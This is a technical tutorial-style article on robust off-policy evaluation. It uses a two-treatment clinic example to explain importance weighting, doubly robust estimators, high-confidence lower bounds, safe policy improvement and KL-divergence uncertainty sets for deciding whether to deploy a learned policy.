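# Robust off-policy evaluation and the decision to deploy a learned policy

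## Judging a decision policy before it is used

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a family of statistical methods that use records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. Researchers call these rules policies. A policy takes the facts available about a case and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A hospital's treatment protocol is a policy, and so is the program that picks the next item on a shopping site. A learned policy is one that an algorithm has fitted to data. *DeepEN* (2025), for instance, presents a learned policy for feeding patients in critical care.

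Standard OPE assumes that the new policy will face the same environment as the old one. Robust OPE drops that assumption. The analyst specifies a set of possible environments, called the uncertainty set, and computes the lowest average reward the policy could earn in any of them. Deciding to deploy the policy because this worst case is good enough requires further assumptions, some of which no calculation on past records can settle.

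Websites often try out a new policy with an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to the old policy or the new one. But *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) points out that such tests take time and money, and that the new policy may turn out to be bad. The objection is much stronger in medicine. *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) describes direct deployment as often risky or unethical, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, says live evaluation on patients is rarely feasible. When a live test is ruled out, the policy has to be judged from records of past decisions.

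Each row of a log records the facts about one case (the context), the action taken, and a number for how things turned out (the reward). A good log also records the propensity, which is the probability with which the logging policy, the one that produced the data, chose that action. No row records the outcome of an action not taken. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives a medical example, in which we learn how a patient fared on the treatment she received but never how she would have fared on the alternative. Collecting more rows doesn't solve this problem, because every new row lacks the same information. Logs also overrepresent whatever actions the old system favoured, as Saito and colleagues note.

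### One decision, or a sequence of them

A policy's value is the average reward it earns in a given environment. Saito and colleagues published logs from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, where the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value there was its click rate. A policy that picked items at random had a value of 0.35%, and a learning algorithm running alongside it reached 0.50%.

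In the simplest setting each case calls for one decision, the reward arrives at once, and the action has no influence on which case comes next. This is the contextual bandit. Write p(x) for the frequency of context x, π(a | x) for the probability that policy π takes action a in that context, and E[r | x, a] for the average reward when it does. The value is then

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) · E[r | x, a].

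Often the action does influence what comes next. A dose given today alters the patient whom the doctor sees tomorrow. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, in which the environment has a state, and the state together with the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. Value becomes the expected sum of rewards along the way, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

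V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the contextual bandit as a Markov decision process without transitions. Most of the ideas about changed environments are easier to understand in this one-step case, so it is the better place to start.

### A clinic with two treatments

Suppose a clinic has been assigning treatments A and B by tossing a fair coin. Its patients fall into two groups, and a reward of 1 means the treatment succeeded.

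| | Share of patients | Success under A | Success under B | Success under the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| All patients | 100% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The candidate policy, which is up for deployment, gives A to everyone. Its value is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. The incumbent policy, now in use, is the coin, which has a value of 0.60. The candidate looks like a clear improvement overall, but group 2 does worse on it than on the coin. A policy that gave A to group 1 and B to group 2 would reach 0.74.

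Of the 1,000 patients in the log, about 500 received A, and about 350 of those recovered. The clinic can estimate the candidate's value directly from these records without having run the candidate. This is the easiest case of OPE because the coin flip gave every patient the same chance of receiving A.

In the formula for value, the clinic chooses the policy π, while the environment determines p(x) and E[r | x, a]. Ordinary OPE replaces one π with another and holds everything else fixed. Dudík and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of rewards for a given context and action does not change over time. This assumption remains the norm. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) includes stationarity among identifying assumptions that it calls largely standard.

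Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, object that the assumption of an unchanged environment is often false, or too coarse an approximation. They also point out that "doubly robust" estimators protect against errors in the analyst's models of rewards and propensities, but not against changes in the environment.

### How the environment can change

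The first kind of change, covariate shift, is a change in which cases arrive. Suppose a nursing home opens next door and group 2 grows from 20% to 50% of arrivals, while both treatments work as well in each group as before. The candidate's value drops to 0.625, while the coin's stays at 0.60 because it does equally well in both groups, so the candidate loses most of its lead. Blanchet and colleagues consider a commercial case in which a firm learns a recommendation policy on American customers and takes it to Europe, where the demographics differ.

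In outcome shift, also called concept drift, the same kind of case responds differently to the same action. If the infection that A treats became partly resistant, A's success rate in group 1 might fall from 0.75 to 0.60. The candidate's value would then be 0.58, lower than the clinic is used to. The coin-flip policy's value would also fall, to 0.54, because half its patients get A, so the candidate would still be the better choice. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate outcome shift with young, educated customers, who buy cloud storage in the United States but may prefer flash drives in some emerging markets, a difference that no recorded feature of the customer explains.

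Transition shift can occur only when patients make repeated visits. Suppose the clinic's patients return after a month, and some move from group 1 to group 2 in between (nobody moves back). In the log, 10% of group 1 patients on A make that move. Then the clinic cuts its follow-up calls, and 30% do. New arrivals don't change, and neither does A's success rate within each group. But under the candidate policy, cutting the calls raises group 2's share at the second visit from 28% to 44% and lowers the success rate at that visit from 0.68 to 0.64.

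The measurement can change too. Suppose a clinic replaces a nurse's examination at four weeks with a phone call, in which patients tend to say they feel fine. Recorded success rises even though patients are no healthier. The inputs of medical prediction models changed in a similar way during the coronavirus pandemic. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes, and models trained on the older codes did worse from 2020 onwards.

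Finally, the clinic might start treating children. This resembles covariate shift but is worse, because the log contains no children to reweight. When group 2 grows, the analyst can at least give more weight to the group 2 patients already in the log. The usual uncertainty sets exclude this possibility by definition. In the sets that Singh and colleagues describe, any case with probability zero in the data has probability zero in every environment under consideration.

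A real change can fit more than one of these categories. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a sepsis alert algorithm at one American hospital. When COVID-19 patients arrived with fevers, the old link between fever and bacterial sepsis no longer held. Daily alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital withdrew the algorithm. This change could be classed as new cases, or equally well as outcome shift, since the algorithm's inputs did not distinguish a COVID fever from any other.

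### Sorting changes by their source

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) classify shifts by which part of the interaction changed. They split one step of interaction into five components: the distribution of starting states, the mechanism that turns a state into an observation, the implementation of the policy, the transition dynamics, and the mechanism that generates rewards. A shift has happened only if at least one of the five now works by a different rule. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule do not count as a shift, however much the scene varies, but a change to two cells per step does. They also label each shift by whether the change happened between training and deployment, during operation, or both.

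A gap in the data therefore doesn't count as a change in the environment. If the candidate policy favours actions that the logging policy seldom took, its results will be hard to predict, but more logging in the same environment would fix that. More data from the original environment would not help if the environment itself had changed, for example because an infection had become resistant.

Two of the five components are easy to overlook. One is policy implementation, which for Wibowo and colleagues includes steps like rounding the policy's internal numbers to fit cheaper hardware. In a clinic, implementation also depends on the clinicians. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that they may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the patient's treatment follows a joint policy of doctor and machine. A clinic that evaluated "A for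 everyone" may therefore get "A for everyone, except when the doctor disagrees".

The other is the observation mechanism, which Wibowo and colleagues illustrate with an agent that begins 70% of its runs on the left and 30% on the right. At first its camera reports the side correctly. Later the proportions are reversed and someone mirrors the camera, so the agent still observes "left" 70% of the time. Two components have changed, but the stream of observations looks the same, at least until the agent moves. The same could happen in the clinic if the patient mix flipped to 20% group 1 and 80% group 2 in the same month that a software update swapped the two group codes. The intake records would still show the familiar 80/20 split, but the candidate's true value would have fallen to 0.55, below the coin's, and the first sign would be patients failing to recover.

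The taxonomy fits the clinic's categories imperfectly. In a one-step model, a drug that stops working and a questionnaire that overstates the drug's benefit both count as changes in the reward mechanism, although only the first harms patients. A model that includes the patient's later health as a state would separate them. The taxonomy also assumes that one knows what changed. Wibowo and colleagues leave the reverse problem, inferring from odd-looking data which component is responsible, to future research.

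They do offer evidence that the distinctions matter. They re-sorted published results for methods that learn to control simulated robots from camera images. On one set of tasks, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate under the harder colour changes and about 81% under the harder changes of camera view. Another method, SGQN, lost about 64% under the colour changes and 43% under the camera changes. These percentages are rough because the baselines come from digitised learning curves. They also ran a small experiment in which three standard learning algorithms kept training in a grid world while one component changed partway through. They scored how well each algorithm adapted on a scale from 0 to 1. After a change in transitions, DQN scored 0.84 and PPO 0.39. After a change in observations, DQN scored 0.53 and PPO 0.73. The exact figures are unreliable, since there were only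 five runs per condition and results varied widely between them. Still, which of the two algorithms scored higher depended on the component that changed, so calling an algorithm "robust to distributional shift" means little without specifying the shift.

### The argument for deployment

A robust evaluation ends in a number, v. It is the candidate's worst value over the uncertainty set, with an allowance for sampling error. The argument that carries weight in practice runs like this:

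1. The sample is large enough.
2. The records show why the logging policy chose the actions it chose.
3. The logging policy tried the actions in question.
4. The deployment environment lies in the uncertainty set.
5. The recorded reward is what matters.

Therefore, the candidate's value in deployment is at least v.

The argument only gives a value for the learned policy. To decide whether to deploy it, the clinic also has to compare that value with the one its current policy would have in the same environment, as the example of the resistant infection showed.

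Sample size is the premise that statisticians handle best. If 350 of 500 patients on A recovered, a 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate (a number that the true rate exceeds in 95% of random samples) is about 0.67, safely above the coin's success rate. If 14 of 20 recovered, the rate is the same but the bound is about 0.53. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that optimising and evaluating a policy on the same observations creates selection bias. A clinic that tried a hundred rules on one log and kept the best one therefore needs new patients to evaluate it on.

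The premise about reasons is guaranteed to hold for the clinic, since nothing about a patient can influence a coin. It is also guaranteed in a randomised trial, and in the data behind *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), an early example of the method, where the logging policy picked articles uniformly at random. Ordinary medical records carry no such guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a doctor whose unrecorded intuition affects the choice of treatment and also correlates with how the patient will do. This is hidden confounding, and it can be mistaken for improvement. For example, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applied standard evaluation practice to a registry of 129,000 stroke patients and got a statistically significant gain.

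The third premise, called overlap or common support, is that the logging policy sometimes took every action the candidate would take, in the same kind of case. If the clinic had always given B to group 2, its log would contain no data on A in that group, and A's success rate there could be anything from 0 to 1. The candidate's value could then be anything from 0.60 to 0.80, and data from more patients treated under the same rule wouldn't narrow that range. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods cannot evaluate such actions or new ones.

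These difficulties tend to occur together. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) treats unrecorded reasons for past decisions, thin coverage and a changed environment as separate obstacles, and finds all three in ordinary applications. For example, past prices reflect a manager's private judgment of the market, and the data may come from regions where the market works differently.

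The premise specific to robust evaluation is that the uncertainty set contains the deployment environment. If it does, the candidate earns at least the robust value there, because the minimum over a collection is no higher than any member of it. If it doesn't, the theorem gives no guarantee. Suppose the clinic allows only for group 2 to grow to 40% of patients. The candidate's worst value is then 0.65, but if group 2 grows to 80%, the candidate earns 0.55. A bigger log would have made the 0.65 more precise but no more relevant. Zhao warns that "a mathematical worst case that excludes the actual deployment shift provides false comfort" and wants uncertainty sets grounded in observed or clinically plausible change.

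The remaining premise concerns the reward, which robust evaluation takes as given and so cannot check. Zhao lists ways a sensible-looking measure can go wrong in hospitals. Rewarding short stays can reward premature discharge, and rewarding adherence ignores whether the treatment works. The economics survey adds that a single number can omit burden, cost, patients' preferences and rare harms. In the clinic, success means recovery at four weeks. If A also doubled relapses at twelve weeks, the other four premises could all hold and the candidate's value would still be 0.70.

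## Estimating a policy's value when only the policy changes

Suppose for now that the environment doesn't change, so the clinic keeps seeing the same mix of patients and both treatments keep working as they did. The clinic has 1,000 records in which a coin flip decided each patient's treatment, and it wants to use them to estimate the value of "A for everyone." It can either reweight the recorded outcomes or predict how the patients who received B would have done on A.

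### Reweighting the records

Inverse propensity weighting multiplies each recorded reward by an importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of the recorded action divided by its propensity. Write μ(a | x) for the probability with which the logging policy took action a in context x. The estimate from n records is

V̂_IPW = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Each patient on A gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, because she represents herself and a similar patient who was assigned to B by the coin flip. Each patient on B gets a weight of 0. Of the 500 patients on A, 350 recovered, so the estimate is 2 × 350 / 1,000 = 0.70.

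To see why this is right on average, fix a context x. The logging policy takes action a with probability μ(a | x), so the expected weighted reward is

Σₐ μ(a | x) · [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] · E[r | x, a] = Σₐ π(a | x) · E[r | x, a].

The μ's cancel, and averaging over contexts gives V(π). The cancellation requires the true propensities and μ(a | x) > 0 wherever π(a | x) > 0. The context distribution p(x) and expected reward E[r | x, a] must also be the same when the candidate policy is deployed as they were in the logged data.

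Being right on average doesn't make the estimate accurate in any one log. If the coin had happened to send 520 patients to A and 364 of them had recovered, the success rate would still be 70%, but the weighted estimate would be 0.728. The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This gives 728 / 1,040 = 0.70, but the method has some bias in small samples. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome under the logging policy. Hanna, Stone and Niekum explain in *Bootstrapping with Models* (2017) that the estimate starts at the logging policy's value and moves towards the candidate's as records accumulate.

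### Predicting the missing outcomes

The direct method fits a model q̂(x, a) of the average reward and averages its predictions over the recorded contexts:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a).

A model that learned each group's success rates would give the correct estimate of 0.70 for "A for everyone". This method uses no large weights, so its variance is low, but its accuracy depends entirely on the model. The tailored policy, A for group 1 and B for group 2, has a true value of 0.74. A model that ignored the groups would predict 0.70 for anyone on A and 0.50 for anyone on B, so its estimate for the tailored policy would be only 0.66. A million more records would not correct this error. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add that such a bias is generally hard to quantify from data, which is why they regard regression-based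 estimates as untrustworthy.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

In the log, the 400 group 1 patients on A averaged 0.05 above the group-blind model's predictions, and the 100 group 2 patients on B averaged 0.20 above them. Each of these patients has a weight of 2, so the correction is (400 × 2 × 0.05 + 100 × 2 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.08, which raises the estimate from 0.66 to the correct 0.74.

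A doubly robust estimate also stays accurate when the weights are wrong but the outcome model is correct. Suppose the analyst doesn't know about the coin and assumes that the clinic gave A with probability 0.8. Weighting alone would then estimate the value of "A for everyone" as 1.25 × 350 / 1,000 = 0.44. The doubly robust estimate stays at 0.70, because a correct outcome model's errors average zero whatever their weights. With both the wrong probability and the wrong outcome model, however, the doubly robust estimate for the tailored policy is 0.785 instead of 0.74.

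A good outcome model also makes the estimate more precise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the smallest variance per record that a well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples as E[w² · Var(r | x, a)] plus the variance across contexts of the candidate's expected reward. For "A for everyone", this minimum is 0.41, compared with 0.91 for plain weighting. One condition is that the model must not be fitted on the records it corrects. Jiang and Li meet this condition by splitting the data into parts, correcting each part with a model fitted on the others, and averaging the results.

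### From an estimate to a lower bound

In the clinic's log, the weighted reward is 2 for 350 patients and 0 for the other 650. Its variance is 4 × 0.35 − 0.70² = 0.91, so the standard error is √(0.91 / 1,000), or about 0.030. If the average is roughly normally distributed, a 95% lower bound is 0.70 − 1.645 × 0.030 = 0.65.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without that assumption. For n independent values in a range of width b, the true mean is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

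sample mean − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here b = 2 and δ = 0.05, so the margin is 0.077 and the bound is 0.62. The normal approximation also uses the measured variance, but this hardly matters here because that variance, 0.91, is close to 1, the largest possible for values between 0 and 2. Nearly all of the difference between the two bounds comes from assuming a bell curve. That assumption is fairly safe for the clinic because no single record can move the estimate by more than 0.002.

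Even so, the choice of bound can decide whether the clinic switches. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) deploy a new policy only when its lower bound reaches the upper bound of the policy in use. Under the normal approximation, A's lower bound is 0.65 and the coin's upper bound is 0.63, so A passes. Under Hoeffding's inequality, A's lower bound is 0.62 and the coin's upper bound is 0.64, so A fails. The clinic would then need about 1,350 records for A to pass with the same gap between the estimated values.

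Bounding each policy separately is wasteful, however, because the clinic only needs to know the difference between them. The estimated improvement is the average of (wᵢ − 1) rᵢ, which counts each recovery on A as +1 and each recovery on B as −1, and it comes to 0.10. Each term again has a range of width 2, so Hoeffding's margin is again 0.077, and the candidate beats the coin by at least 0.02. The clinic can switch to the candidate based on the records it already has, without assuming a bell curve.

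### Actions the log barely contains

Suppose the clinic had tossed its coin only for group 1 and given A to just 1% of group 2. Among 200 group 2 patients, about two would have received A. Each has a weight of 100, so each recovery adds 0.1 to the estimate, and the true standard error is about 0.10.

The analyst may not be able to tell from the log how serious this problem is. In about 13% of such logs, no group 2 patient receives A. The estimate is then around 0.60, which is wrong by 0.10. It still looks precise, because the standard error computed from the records is 0.029, slightly smaller than with the fair coin.

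If group 2 never receives A, weighting gives 0.60 however large the log is, the lowest value in the 0.60 to 0.80 range consistent with the data. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that when rewards cannot be negative, missing actions can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound remains valid. This depends on how the clinic codes its rewards. If it scored recovery as 0 and failure as −1, the missing patients would count as 0, the best possible score, and the estimate would be −0.20 when the true value is −0.30. The paper rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so none are negative.

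Self-normalising also removes this protection. Only group 1's records would carry weight, so the estimate would be group 1's success rate of 0.75, although the data are compatible with a policy value of 0.60. The direct method would use whatever its model extrapolates for group 2 on A.

### Ten decisions in a row

Importance weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. Suppose each patient makes ten visits, the clinic tosses the coin at every one, and the candidate prescribes one particular treatment at each visit. The chance that all ten tosses agree with the candidate is 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 recorded trajectories (each the whole sequence for one patient), about 10 match, each with a weight of 1,024, and the other 9,990 have a weight of zero. If 70% of patients who follow the candidate throughout recover, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.27. With twenty visits, about one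 trajectory in a million would match.

Per-decision weighting uses the fact that a treatment in March cannot affect a reward in February. It weights the reward at step t only by the actions taken up to then:

V̂_PD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ (wᵢ₀ · wᵢ₁ ⋯ wᵢₜ) rᵢₜ.

The estimate of the reward at the first visit now uses about 5,000 trajectories and the estimate at the third visit about 1,250, though the estimate at the tenth still uses 10. The method needs no new assumption about the environment. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* that they used it in most of their applications at Adobe. It doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, as with recovery at discharge.

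Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product of weights by learning a function Q(s, a), the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the candidate afterwards. It begins with Q₀ = 0 and repeatedly fits, by regression over all recorded steps,

Qₖ(s, a) ≈ r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) · Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next recorded state. After ten rounds, Q₁₀ covers all ten visits, and averaging it over the starting states and the candidate's first actions gives the value. All 100,000 visits contribute to the fit, and about half of them took the candidate's action. A patient who departed from the candidate's plan at the first visit can still provide evidence about the fourth.

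This works only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. If A becomes less effective with repeated use and the state doesn't record earlier doses, the method will join segments of records from patients who aren't comparable. The regression must also be able to represent Q, and the data must cover the states the candidate policy would reach and the actions it would take there. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that evaluation needs data only along the candidate's trajectories, whereas finding the best policy needs data along the best policy's trajectories.

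Jiang and Li show how much the assumption about the state buys. They consider the case where the state is simply the entire history, so that no two different histories can be pooled, and prove that the variance of any unbiased estimator is then at least

Σₜ E[(w₁ ⋯ wₜ₋₁)² · Var(V(sₜ))],

where the variance is over the next state, given the history so far. The squared product of weights appears in the bound itself, so a cleverer unbiased estimator can't get rid of it. Only additional knowledge about the environment can.

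They also extend the doubly robust estimator to sequences by working backwards from the last step:

V̂ₜ = Σₐ π(a | sₜ) · Q̂(sₜ, a) + wₜ (rₜ + γ V̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

With Q̂ = 0, this is per-decision weighting. If Q̂ is good, the weights multiply only small errors, and in the whole-history case the estimator attains the lower bound on variance when Q̂ is perfect.

Jiang and Li compared the estimators on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the logging policy chose among three actions at random. They trained a policy on 2,000 trajectories, blended it with the random one in four proportions, and evaluated each blend on 5,000 more trajectories. In all four cases the doubly robust estimator, at its best split of the data between fitting and evaluation, had a lower error than per-decision weighting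 with or without self-normalisation, even though those methods used all 5,000 trajectories. Even with a constant guess in place of Q̂, it usually beat them. On a simulated sailing task, self-normalised weighting did as well as the doubly robust estimator in two of the four cases. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, later extended the estimator and reported mean squared errors often orders of magnitude below those of existing methods.

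### High-confidence evaluation

Hoeffding's inequality worked tolerably for one coin flip because the weighted rewards could not exceed 2. Over a sequence their range explodes. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with a 20-step version of Mountain Car and 100,000 trajectories. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest they observed was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion. They computed 95% lower bounds from four inequalities:

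| Inequality | What it depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value, sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value, shape of the sample | 0.055 |
| Their truncated version of empirical Bernstein | A chosen cutoff, variance below it | 0.154 |

Since returns lie between 0 and 1, the two negative bounds are useless. The truncated bound relies on the fact that lowering the largest values of a non-negative quantity can only lower its mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the original one. Replace each weighted return Xᵢ by Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

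V(π) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2 s² ln(2/δ) / n),

where Ȳ and s² are the sample mean and variance of the Yᵢ. A high cutoff c inflates the middle term, and a low one discards real reward. The best value in the example was around 100. The analyst mustn't tune c on the data that go into the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it on one twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound on the rest.

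They then tried the method on online advertising, with a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The logging policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 steps and the candidate about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the candidate's lower bound was 0.077, just above the logging policy's value. They thought this might not justify the cost of switching, and another 3 million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803. So the method can certify a real improvement of about 12%, but it takes millions of users. The environment also could not change between logging and evaluation in this test, because the same simulator produced both the log and the true values.

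### Keeping the incumbent by default

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a companion paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), turns the bound into a procedure for replacing a policy:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for a single candidate that looks good and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound on the test set.
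4. Deploy it if the bound reaches a required value, such as the incumbent's. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

The split is needed because testing even two policies on the same data can double the chance of approving a bad one. The guarantee also covers each proposal separately, so a company that repeats the procedure every month becomes more likely over time to approve at least one bad policy.

Thomas and colleagues call the procedure safe if step 3 uses the exact truncated bound, whose error rate is at most δ at any sample size. They call it "semi-safe" if step 3 uses an approximate bound, from either a t-test or the bootstrap. The t-test assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the log with replacement, recalculates the estimate on each, and sets the bound from the spread of the results. Hanna and colleagues note that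 the bootstrap has strong guarantees as the sample grows but none at a fixed size. The clinic's log with no group 2 patients on A shows why, since resampling it cannot produce such a patient.

Thomas and colleagues drew samples of 20 to 2,000 from a distribution with a long upper tail, 100,000 times over, and counted how often each 95% bound exceeded the true mean. The exact bound never did, so it was far more cautious than necessary. The bootstrap erred about 5% of the time at every sample size, as intended, while the t-test erred less often with small samples and approached 5% as samples grew. On Mountain Car, the basic version of the procedure needed 900 trajectories to approve an improvement with the exact bound, while a repeated version needed as few as 50 with the bootstrap. In that repeated version, the share of wrongly approved policies stayed below 0.6% under every bound.

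These results favour the approximate bounds when data are scarce, at least on tasks like these. Thomas and colleagues also defend them because all the guarantees, including the exact one, assume a stationary environment. If that assumption is false, they suggest, treating an average as normally distributed may be a minor error by comparison.

The estimator used to compute the bound also matters. Jiang and Li ran a similar procedure on Mountain Car, picking the candidate with the highest V̂ − Cσ̂, where σ̂ is the standard error and C sets the caution level. The doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements than per-decision weighting, mainly because the procedure could not accept a policy very different from the random one when it used weighting. However, most of the candidates were good, which favored less cautious selection. In a second experiment, they deliberately trained the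 candidates to perform badly. The procedure then accepted more bad policies at lower values of C, but with 5,000 trajectories and the same C, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as weighting.

Weighting generally has the problem of favoring familiar policies. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that candidates close to the logging policy get estimates with lower variance, so they are more likely to pass. A company that always deploys the winner and logs only that policy's decisions will tend to keep approving similar policies. The paper proposes deploying several different approved policies at once, so that the next log covers a wider range of decisions.

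*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) builds the caution into the policy instead of testing for it afterwards. The "bootstrapping" in the title is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap. The algorithm counts how often each action occurs in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the incumbent's probability for that action and optimises only over the other actions. In the clinic that gave A to 1% of group 2, it would keep the old rule for group 2 and switch group 1 to A, for a value of about 0.74. That is better than "A for everyone", but only because the old rule happened to suit group 2, and the algorithm would have copied a bad rule too.

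Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most a stated amount worse than the incumbent. If the maximum return is held fixed, the guarantee weakens linearly with the planning horizon, while the data needed for importance-weighted tests grow exponentially. But the theory's thresholds for the number of records are very high. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence in the clinic, the number that is sufficient under the earlier theorem they build on is more than 5,000 records of each treatment in each group, and the clinic has 1,000 records in total. In practice, they treat the threshold as a setting to tune. Their algorithms did better than existing ones on randomly generated problems, both on average and in the worst runs, and a looser variant with no safety theorem was even safer in most experiments.

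### Tightening the bounds

More recent methods seek higher bounds from the same log, often by using a model. Hanna and colleagues had already combined the bootstrap with a learned model of the environment. Such a bound can be much tighter, but if the true dynamics lie outside the class of models considered, it converges to the wrong value as data accumulate. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to problems small enough to list every state and action. *PERRY* (2025) gives two ways to construct confidence intervals from real records supplemented by synthetic ones.

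Instead of cutting large weights off at c, a 2024 method described in the economics survey shrinks them with a logarithm. Unlike most bounds, the method's bounds remain valid when the analyst also uses them to select a policy. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) distinguishes bounds for one policy fixed in advance from bounds that hold for all policies in a class at once, and explains that extending the first kind to a whole class usually makes the result intractable.

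In *CoinDICE*, Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) learn a single correction for how often the candidate would visit each state and action, relative to the log. This avoids both the product of weights and the propensities, but it requires features rich enough to represent Q. Their lower bound is the lowest value given by any reweighting of the n recorded rows that stays within a distance ξ/n of equal weights.

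In a simplified version for the clinic, distance is the average squared difference between each row's relative weight and 1, and ξ is 2.7, the value that corresponds to a one-sided 95% bound. The lowest reweighted average is then 0.70 − √(0.0027 × 0.91) = 0.65, the same as the normal approximation gave. An ordinary confidence bound is therefore a worst case over a small set of alternative data distributions. That set shrinks as the log grows, because it only has to cover sampling error. A set meant to cover a new mix of patients, or a drug that has stopped working, has to stay the same size however many records the clinic collects.

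## The worst-case value over a set of possible environments

A set that has to cover a real change needs a boundary, and that requires a measure of how far one environment is from another. Blanchet and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Their uncertainty set contains every environment within KL divergence δ of the logged one, and the robust value of a policy is its lowest average reward over that set:

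V_δ(π) = inf { E_P[R(π)] : KL(P ‖ P₀) ≤ δ }.

P₀ is the environment that produced the log, P is any other environment, and R(π) is the reward from a case when π picks the action. The infimum is the greatest lower bound, which here amounts to the minimum. The radius δ is unrelated to the error probability that δ denoted in Hoeffding's inequality.

An environment in this sense is a joint distribution that specifies how often each kind of patient arrives and how each would fare on A and on B, so the set includes covariate shifts, outcome shifts and mixtures of the two. The analyst has to choose δ, and Blanchet and colleagues show one way to do this with voting records from Michigan cities.

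### Measuring distance with KL divergence

When the possible cases z can be listed, the divergence is

KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ_z P(z) ln( P(z) / P₀(z) ).

The ratio compares how often z occurs in the new environment with how often it occurred in the logged one, and the sum averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new environment. The result is zero if the two environments are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and P₀ generally changes the result, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the everyday sense.

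The divergence KL(P ‖ P₀) measures how quickly evidence accumulates that cases come from a new environment P rather than from P₀. Each complete case from P adds this amount, on average, to the log of the likelihood ratio in favour of P. At a divergence of 0.02, a typical run of 100 cases favours P by about e², or 7 to 1. At 0.2, ten cases typically give the same ratio.

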